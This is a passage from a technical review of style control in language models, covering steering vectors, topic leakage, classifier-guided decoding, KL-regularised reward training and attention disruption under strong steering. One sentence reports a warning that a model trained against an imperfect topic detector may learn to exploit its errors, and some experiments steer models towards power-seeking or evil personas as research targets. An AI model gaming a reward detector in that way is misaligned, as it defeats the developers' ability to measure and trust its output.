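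The same thing happens with sentiment. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small model to write positive or negative film reviews. Given openings on other subjects, it tended to turn them into film reviews. They got better results by using the small model only to guide a larger one, comparing how probable each next word was in a positive review and in a negative one. Words like "cinematic" are common in both, so the comparison largely cancels them out and mainly affects words that express praise or criticism. In a human evaluation with 50 openings from books, both methods produced the requested tone, but only the guided text still read like a book.

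This remedy works only for subjects that both sets of examples share. Positive and negative film reviews are both about films, but comparing Trump's tweets with other people's leaves his favourite subjects in the score. The comparison texts would have to cover the same subjects in a different style, and for most writers such texts are hard to find.

The leak also grows with the strength of the control. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) measures it as "corpus resemblance", a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text comes from the collection used to train the control signal. In *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022), a higher weight on the requested sentiment or topic made texts fit the request better, but also made them less varied and more like the training collection. Some of that resemblance is desirable when the request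 is for a topic, but it is a side effect when the request is for a positive tone, since a cheerful text need not look like the reviews from which the model learned that tone.

Controlling style can change other properties of a text besides its topic. The covariance formula applies to any property, and de Langis and colleagues found several unrequested changes after training models on pairs of styles. The models' negative, formal texts contained more anger than their negative, informal ones, and style control also changed the factual claims in completions of Wikipedia sentences.

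### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested directly whether a topic in the examples ends up in a steering vector. They took ten *AxBench* concepts, sorted the example instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of the same size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group.

They then computed steering vectors from the skewed set and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each one pointed in the direction of the planted topic. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

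| Vector | Similarity to the planted topic | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.849 | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | about 0.62 | 0.543 |
| Planted topic removed by hand | 0 | | 0.583 |

The similarities are for the skewed set, and the scores are *AxBench* composites out of 2. The unfiltered vector had mostly captured the topic, and its score fell by 46%. The filtered vector kept 88% of its score, although the filter had no information about each example's topic. Filtering recovered 86% of the difference between the unfiltered vector and the one from which the researchers had removed the topic themselves.

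The similarities are strong evidence that topics leak into steering vectors. The scores are harder to interpret, because a composite does not show whether the texts lost relevance or lost the concept. Both are likely. The program scales every vector to the same length before adding it, and if a vector has a similarity of 0.849 to the topic, the part of it perpendicular to the topic is only 53% of its length. At the same strength, it therefore pushes the text more towards the wrong subject and less towards the concept. A skew of 90% is also extreme for most collections of examples, though perhaps not for one person's posts if they have a favourite subject.

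The leak also appears in ordinary data, in the words that a vector favours. For a concept about dates in computer programs, the words closest to the difference-in-means vector in one model were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those closest to the filtered vector were pieces of code for handling dates and times.

### How the filter works

The filter uses examples of many concepts, and it keeps the directions in which the target concept stands out from the others. It has five steps:

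1. Average the activations of each concept's examples, then average those averages to get a common centre. Subtract the centre from every activation.
2. Take the target concept's average after this subtraction, δₜ. This is the unfiltered vector.
3. For each concept c, compute a matrix S_c that records how far its examples lie from the centre in every direction.
4. Subtract the other concepts' average matrix, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's matrix.
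5. Find the k directions in which the result is largest, and keep only the part of δₜ that lies along them.

In symbols, with N other concepts and centred activations h̃,

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \tilde{h}_{c,i}\,\tilde{h}_{c,i}^{\top}, \qquad A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{N}\sum_{c \ne t} S_c, \qquad v_t = W_t W_t^{\top}\delta_t$$

Here n_c is the number of examples of concept c. The columns of Wₜ are the k leading eigenvectors of Aₜ, the directions sought in step 5.

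A small invented case with two directions shows the effect. Suppose the target's average lies 1 unit from the centre along the concept direction and 2 units along a topic direction, and that its examples vary around the average with a variance of 0.5 each way. The unfiltered vector is (1, 2), which has a similarity of 0.89 to the topic. The other concepts' examples vary little along the concept direction (0.2) but a lot along the topic direction (20). With r = 1,

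$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 & 2 \\ 2 & -15.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading direction is about (0.99, 0.12), so the filtered vector has a similarity of only 0.12 to the topic.

The filter removed the topic because the other concepts' examples varied along it. If they had varied by only 0.2 in that direction as well, the leading direction would have been that of (1, 2), and the filter would have changed nothing at any value of r. Similarly, when the goal is to imitate a politician, the filter cannot separate the politician's style from the subject of their opponents if nobody else in the data writes about those opponents. It needs examples by other people on the same subjects, much as the comparison of positive and negative reviews does.

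The filter does not need many other concepts. In a separate test on 20 *AxBench* concepts, using 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. The score was highest with 20 and declined with 50. On the full benchmark, adding the filter to difference-in-means vectors raised the composite score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models. Even a perfectly clean vector can reduce relevance, because most *AxBench* concepts are themselves topics.

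### Guided decoding and reward training

The reweighting formula describes an ideal that several real methods approximate. The closest match is decoding with a classifier. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule for the next token:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{style}) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(\text{style} \mid x_{\le i})$$

The classifier estimates the last factor, the probability that the finished text will have the style given everything written so far. If the classifier were perfect, sampling this way would match the reweighting formula with s(x) = log P(style | x) and a = 1. The model would write styled texts in the same proportions to one another as before, and no other texts.

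To strengthen the style, Krause and colleagues raise the classifier's probability to a power ω greater than 1, which corresponds to a = ω. Yang and Klein mention a similar adjustment but do not use it, because it departs from Bayes' rule. Besides selecting for the style, a control with ω above 1 favours the texts in which the classifier is most confident, and those may be the ones full of the person's favourite subjects.

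Applying the power word by word also doesn't give the same result as the whole-text formula. Suppose every continuation after word A has a 50% chance of counting as styled, while after word B half the continuations are certain to count and half have no chance. The classifier gives both words 0.5. With ω = 2, the program squares this and gives both 0.25. The formula squares each continuation's probability before averaging, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. Word-by-word decoding leaves out a quantity that *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) calls the "continuation mass".

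A program can correct for this by writing several drafts at once and repeatedly replacing the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, as in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). Weighting finished drafts is simpler, but the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with their distance from the target, so strong control takes a lot of computation. Practical systems also take shortcuts. Yang and Klein's program, for instance, considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

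Reward training leads to the same formula by another route. The developer trains a model π to earn a high reward r(x) but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model p:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

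$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the reweighting formula with the reward as the style score and a = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger control. With no penalty, the best model writes only the text with the highest reward, even if that text is off topic.

Actual training only approaches this optimum. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), many common algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. The two failures need different remedies. If a style reward is higher for off-topic texts, better training will only bring the model closer to a bad target.

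Activation steering fits the reweighting formula least well. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, adding a vector multiplies each possible next token's probability by an exponential of the strength. In real models, *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that the log-odds of the preferred behaviour rise roughly linearly at low strengths, as reweighting predicts, but depart from that line at higher strengths and can collapse.

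When Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the behaviour score peaked and then fell. Under reweighting, the average style score changes with control strength at a rate equal to the score's variance, which is never negative, so stronger control cannot lower the average. Something other than reweighting must explain the fall, such as damage to the model's attention and fluency.

### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

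Xenos and colleagues say that steering creates a "fundamental trade-off" between expressing a concept and the quality of the output. If this means every gain in style must reduce content, the formula contradicts it. In the worked example, content stayed at 0.75 in the second version and rose in the third.

Even when the covariance is negative, a developer can control the topic as well. Shapira and colleagues prove that a single extra term can hold a second property at its original level while staying as close as possible to the result of ordinary reward training. For topic and style, the controlled model becomes

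$$p_{a,b}(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{a\,s(x) + b\,c(x)}, \qquad b = \log\frac{m_{\text{off}}(a)}{m_{\text{on}}(a)}$$

where m_on and m_off are the averages of e^{as} over the uncontrolled model's on-topic and off-topic texts. In the first version of the worked example, b is 1.64 at a = 2.

| Control | Content | Style | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only, a = 2 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Style and topic, a = 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
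| Style and topic, a = 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

At the same strength, the extra term weakens the style somewhat but doubles joint success. Raising the strength to 3 then makes the style stronger than before, with no loss of content.

This depends on a reliable way to measure whether a text stays on topic. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They gave a proof for their correction but did not test it in training. A topic detector is probably easier to build than their agreement detector, which has to recognise hints and selective framing, but it would still have to catch a text that mentions the topic once and then moves to another.

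The model must also be able to write texts that are both on topic and in style. Reweighting can make a rare text common only if the model already gives it some probability. De Langis and colleagues' results on pairs of styles illustrate the case where a combination is rare but possible. They trained a separate model for each pair, with a penalty for departing from the original model, and counted how often both styles appeared.

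| Requested styles | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and formal | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Negative and informal | 34.1% | 60.3% |
| Positive and informal | 23.9% | 46.0% |
| Negative and formal | 7.0% | 37.5% |

The researchers suggest that the penalty suppresses rare combinations, and the rarest, negative and formal text, did end up with the lowest share after training. But its share also grew the most, by a factor of more than five. Before training, negativity and formality tended to exclude each other. Of the texts, 41.1% were negative and 42.0% were formal, so 17% would have been both if the two were independent, but only 7.0% were. After training, independence would have given 42% and the actual share was 37.5%, so most of the conflict had gone. The same classifiers supplied the rewards and measured the results, which may make the results look better than they are,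 and the test combined two styles rather than a topic and a style. Still, a conflict in a model's ordinary writing can evidently shrink a great deal when training rewards both qualities.

Some requests make topic and style compete. If the style includes constant attacks on political opponents and the request is for a short text about C++, every sentence about the opponents leaves less room for C++, whichever scores are used. In other cases the conflict is only apparent. Xenos and colleagues steered a model towards accountability while it answered a question about a company's quarterly profits. One method produced a paragraph on personal responsibility and society that never mentioned profits. The filtered method produced an answer that discussed the profits and described each quarter as accountable for its share. The model judge gave both answers the same mark for the concept, but gave the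 first 0 out of 2 for relevance and the second 2.

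## What strong steering does inside the model

Very strong steering weakened the style itself in Bas and Novak's tests. Reweighting whole texts cannot explain this result, which comes from how the added vector affects the model's computation of the next word.

### From a list of numbers to a word

A token's list of activations passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a change and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model compares the finished list h with a stored list w_z for every word z it knows. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which gives the word a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

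$$P(z) = \frac{e^{\,w_z \cdot h}}{\sum_y e^{\,w_y \cdot h}}$$

If a developer adds αv to h just before this step, the score of z changes by α(w_z · v). Words whose stored lists point in the same direction as v become more likely. Developers usually add the vector near the middle of the stack instead. It still carries through to the last layer, but the later layers also process it, so its effect is harder to predict. The vector is added again at every token, and each word the model picks becomes part of the text it continues.

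### Most words rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model without those later layers. It makes four main assumptions:

- Every context (the words so far) has its own list of numbers, which training can set freely.
- The model has learned the word probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- A concept is a set of words, and no word belongs to two concepts.
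- Each context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context from its own concept.

The steering vector is the difference in means between contexts that have the target concept and contexts that lack it. Its effect on a word then depends on a single number, the word's log-odds M(z). This is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus the average after contexts without it. The steered probability in context c is

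$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p(y \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}$$

The same reweighting formula applies to single words. A word gains probability only while its log-odds are above the current average. That average rises with steering strength, so the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls. The words with the highest log-odds always rise, and those with the lowest always fall. Words from the target concept peak at a higher strength than other words. Some of those other words peak at a negative strength, so their probability only falls as the developer steers towards the concept.

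Suppose a model is writing about C++ and has four possible next words. The second and third columns give made-up values for their probabilities in a plain context and a joyful one, and the steering vector is the difference between the two columns.

| Next word | Plain (α = 0) | Joyful (α = 1) | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compiler | 70% | 30% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| nice | 20% | 25% | 10.5% | 0.3% |
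| joyful | 8% | 27% | 30.7% | 7.3% |
| ecstatic | 2% | 18% | 54.5% | 92.3% |

At a strength of 1, the model matches the joyful context exactly. Stronger steering exaggerates the differences between the joyful and plain contexts. "Nice" peaks at a strength below 1 and "joyful" at about 1.6. By 4, the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time, and "compiler", the only word tied to the subject, has disappeared.

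A full language model has a different limit. Before the final comparison, it rescales the list to a standard size, so if αv is very large, the original numbers almost disappear. The paper proves that when a developer steers every token of the prompt, the word scores approach values that depend only on v. At that limit, a request for a recipe and a question about profits would get the same next-word probabilities. At a strength of 200, the most likely words under steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

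### The cost in cross-entropy

The theory also covers cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of existing text. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where π_j is how often context j occurs and Var_j(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the words that may follow it. Because the increase depends on the square of α, weak steering costs very little. In the plain C++ context, a strength of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.003 and a strength of 0.2 by 0.012, four times as much. Comprehensibility followed a similar pattern in the emotion study by Diallo and colleagues, though readability and cross-entropy are different things.

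The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". In the simplified model this is true almost by definition, because a model that already predicts its training text perfectly can only get worse at it. The result also doesn't distinguish damage from successful steering, since a model steered to write joyfully will predict ordinary text less well even if the user is happy with what it writes.

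### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including traits such as joy and topics such as mathematics. The rise and fall of word probabilities appeared across the models, although steering an early layer often promoted words unrelated to the concept. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose slowly at steering strengths near zero and levelled off at extreme strengths, as predicted.

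The predicted S-shaped rise in the concept's presence was less reliable. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. With the small model Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise was partly an error by the model judge, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of it.

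The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. This may be why the concept's presence usually kept rising here, while Bas and Novak's behaviour score fell at high strengths. For example, the judge would find the concept in a text that repeats "joyful" forty times, but that text may well get a low behaviour score.

The theory leaves out much of what matters for style. It allows only one concept per context, but a text about C++ in Trump's manner combines a subject and a style from the first sentence. Many styles also depend on sentence length or irony, which no set of words captures. The simplified model lacks attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use the request while generating text.

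### How steering can move attention off the request

Each layer computes attention in many units called heads. For the token it is processing, a head forms a list of numbers called a query, q. Every token so far has a matching list called a key, k_j. The head scores each token by q · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. The head then combines information from the tokens in those proportions.

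Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study a kind of steering that adds a vector λr to the query. The score of token j becomes

$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{(q + \lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_j + \frac{\lambda\,(r \cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the extra term is the same for every token, softmax cancels it and the attention weights don't change. Otherwise, attention moves towards the tokens whose keys best match r.

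Suppose the token "C++" in a request has a score of 4 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. "C++" then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20), or 73%, of the attention. Let d be 4, and let r · k be −1 for "C++" and 1 for each of the others.

| Strength λ | Score of "C++" | Score of each other token | Attention on "C++" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5% |

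At a strength of 4, the head gives the subject of the request no more attention than any other token.

Real attention is concentrated in much the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues steered the model towards seeking power and measured how much attention these tokens lost. At a steering strength of 4, the tokens lost at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, counting each head at each step of writing as one case.

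The model's answers also changed when the researchers gave it 100 school maths problems at a steering strength of 5. The last row shows the version corrected with their remedy.

| | Correct answers | Wrong claims that information is missing | Power-seeking score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Query steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| Corrected query steering | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

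One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15. The steered model replied in fluent English that the cost of the pizza "is not provided".

### Removing the harmful part of the vector

The remedy starts from the keys of 4,000 ordinary examples. For each head, Luo and colleagues take the differences between the keys of important tokens and the keys of the rest. They find the few directions U that account for most of these differences and remove them from the steering vector:

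$$\tilde{r} = r - U U^{\top} r$$

In the C++ example, the direction to remove runs from the other tokens' keys to the key of "C++". Once it is removed, r shifts all 21 scores equally, so "C++" keeps its 73%. The researchers correct only the 20% of heads most prone to the problem. They also tried removing the main directions in which any keys differ, but this largely eliminated the steering effect, so this kind of steering evidently works by moving attention to some extent.

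On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on four tests of reasoning and instruction following was 59.6 without steering, 26.6 with query steering and 55.5 with the correction. Luo and colleagues report that the correction reduces the loss of utility by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95% of the steering effect, and these averages give a factor of about 8. The comparison uses the steering strength that produced the most target behaviour, where the uncorrected method does a lot of damage, but the correction also preserved utility much better across the range of strengths they tried.

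A further experiment suggests that moving attention causes the loss of utility. The researchers steered only the most affected heads, using either the part of the vector that the correction keeps or the part it removes. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss of utility. The removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss.

In the test closest to style control, the model had to find a fact in a long text and put its whole answer in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of text, it found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with the correction. Query steering without the correction also produced the quotation marks less often than with it (36.4% against 71.6%).

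None of these tests asked for an essay or a letter on a given subject. It is plausible that styled writing drifts off topic for the same reason, since a model that fails to use a stated price could also fail to use a stated subject, but this is an inference. The analysis also covers only steering of the query. Most steering studies of style and emotion add the vector to the main list of numbers, which changes queries, keys and everything computed from them at once. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

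### A few heads that control style

If style depends on only a few parts of the model, steering just those parts should disturb the rest less. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues looked for such parts in *Steering at the Source* (2026). They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil, and traced the layers at which each persona's direction appeared. In both models, the direction changed sharply at a single attention layer. Within that layer, three heads contributed most to nearly every persona.

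Izawa and colleagues then switched off these heads in Qwen and similar heads in two other layers. The persona largely disappeared from the model's answers, although the model still had instructions to adopt one. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed steady. This is good evidence that the heads matter for style and are not needed for factual knowledge.

The study also found that, for all personas except hallucination, the model's score on MMLU, a standard benchmark, stayed within 0.5% of the original, even at strengths where its writing had collapsed. The table follows one answer about recycling from a model already instructed to be funny. A model judge gave the scores, which run from 0 to 100.

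| Strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The first step raised humour by 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. By the last step, the answer was mostly the word "like", repeated with scattered commas, though it still opened with a garbled joke about recycling. MMLU scores probably don't reflect this repetition because a multiple-choice answer is too short to become repetitive.

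To compare where to steer, the researchers calculated the average persona score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, adding the vector to a full layer's output scored 17.8, while steering only the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. Three of the four exceptions involved making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

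Three people checked the judge by choosing between paired texts, and they agreed with it about 92% of the time. Each pair had one text that scored above 80 and one that scored 10 to 30, so the check shows that the judge can detect a collapse but doesn't show whether it can detect a mild decline. The coherence score also depends partly on whether the answer shows an understanding of the question, so it does not cleanly separate fluency from relevance. In two larger models, the researchers found similar heads spread over several layers, which may make them harder to target.

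### Steering only some tokens

Another approach steers in the usual place, but only on the tokens that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate activations from compassionate and dismissive answers. Each token has a projection ρ onto the steering direction, and the boundary between the two kinds of answer lies at ρ = m.

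One of their methods moves any token below the boundary to a fixed target on the compassionate side. The other, the mirror method, reflects it across:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. If the boundary is at 5 and α is 1, a token at 3 moves to 7, one at 4.9 moves to 5.1, and one at 6 stays at 6. Ordinary steering would move all three by the same amount.

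The researchers told two models to be dismissive towards distressed users and then steered them towards compassion. A model judge scored both dismissiveness and compassion from 0 to 100.

| | Llama-3.3-70B: compassion | Coherence | Qwen3.6-27B: compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to be compassionate | 81 | 94 | 83 | 95 |
| Instructed to be dismissive | 25 | 88 | 20 | 91 |
| Dismissive, fixed steering | 78 | 87 | 71 | 95 |
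| Dismissive, fixed target | 75 | 91 | 77 | 95 |
| Dismissive, mirror method | 71 | 95 | 78 | 95 |

All three methods restored most of the compassion. They lost little coherence, partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the compassionate model's coherence. At other settings and in long conversations, the selective methods degraded less than fixed steering. Over ten turns with Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under fixed steering but stayed stable under the mirror method. At high strengths, fixed steering also lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to 1,000.

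The mirror method achieved this partly by steering less. In similar tests on honesty, it raised the score less than fixed steering did on both models (62 against 75 on Llama and 54 against 80 on Qwen). A user who needs as much of a trait as possible might still prefer fixed steering.

In the experiments by Herbster and colleagues, MMLU scores changed more than coherence did. Llama's score fell from 82.2 by about 7 points under fixed steering towards compassion and by 13 under fixed steering towards honesty. Izawa and colleagues had found almost no change. One likely reason for the difference is that they steered only the tokens of the answer, while Herbster and colleagues also steered the question, which changes the information the model takes from it. Steering the prompt also made the trait stronger. Under fixed steering, Llama scored 78 for compassion when all tokens were steered and 62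 when only the reply was. Steering only the reply may therefore protect content but weaken the style somewhat.

### What a rater would see

When probability concentrates on a few words, the output should become repetitive. As steering gets stronger, fluency ratings should fall first, while style ratings may stay high for a while if the repeated words belong to the style. An answer can stay relevant after it stops being fluent, as the recycling answer did. At extreme strengths, relevance should disappear too, because the prompt no longer affects the output.

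Attention rerouting should produce fluent text that drifts from the request. The text may stay on the general subject but miss details, such as a price, a length limit or one of two points the user asked about. A rater who sees only the text would notice nothing wrong, and one who also sees the request might call the text partly relevant. The problem should be worse with long requests.

A steering vector that contains a topic as well as a style should produce fluent text on the wrong subject. This could look like severe rerouting, but the unwanted subject should be the same across requests. If a model steered towards a politician's style answers questions about C++, cooking and cloning with attacks on the same opponents, the vector is the likely cause. Attention is the more likely cause if the model merely leaves out something different each time.

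These predictions still need testing with human raters. A suitable test would use requests with several details that raters can check one by one, because a single relevance score would not show whether the text missed a detail or changed the subject.
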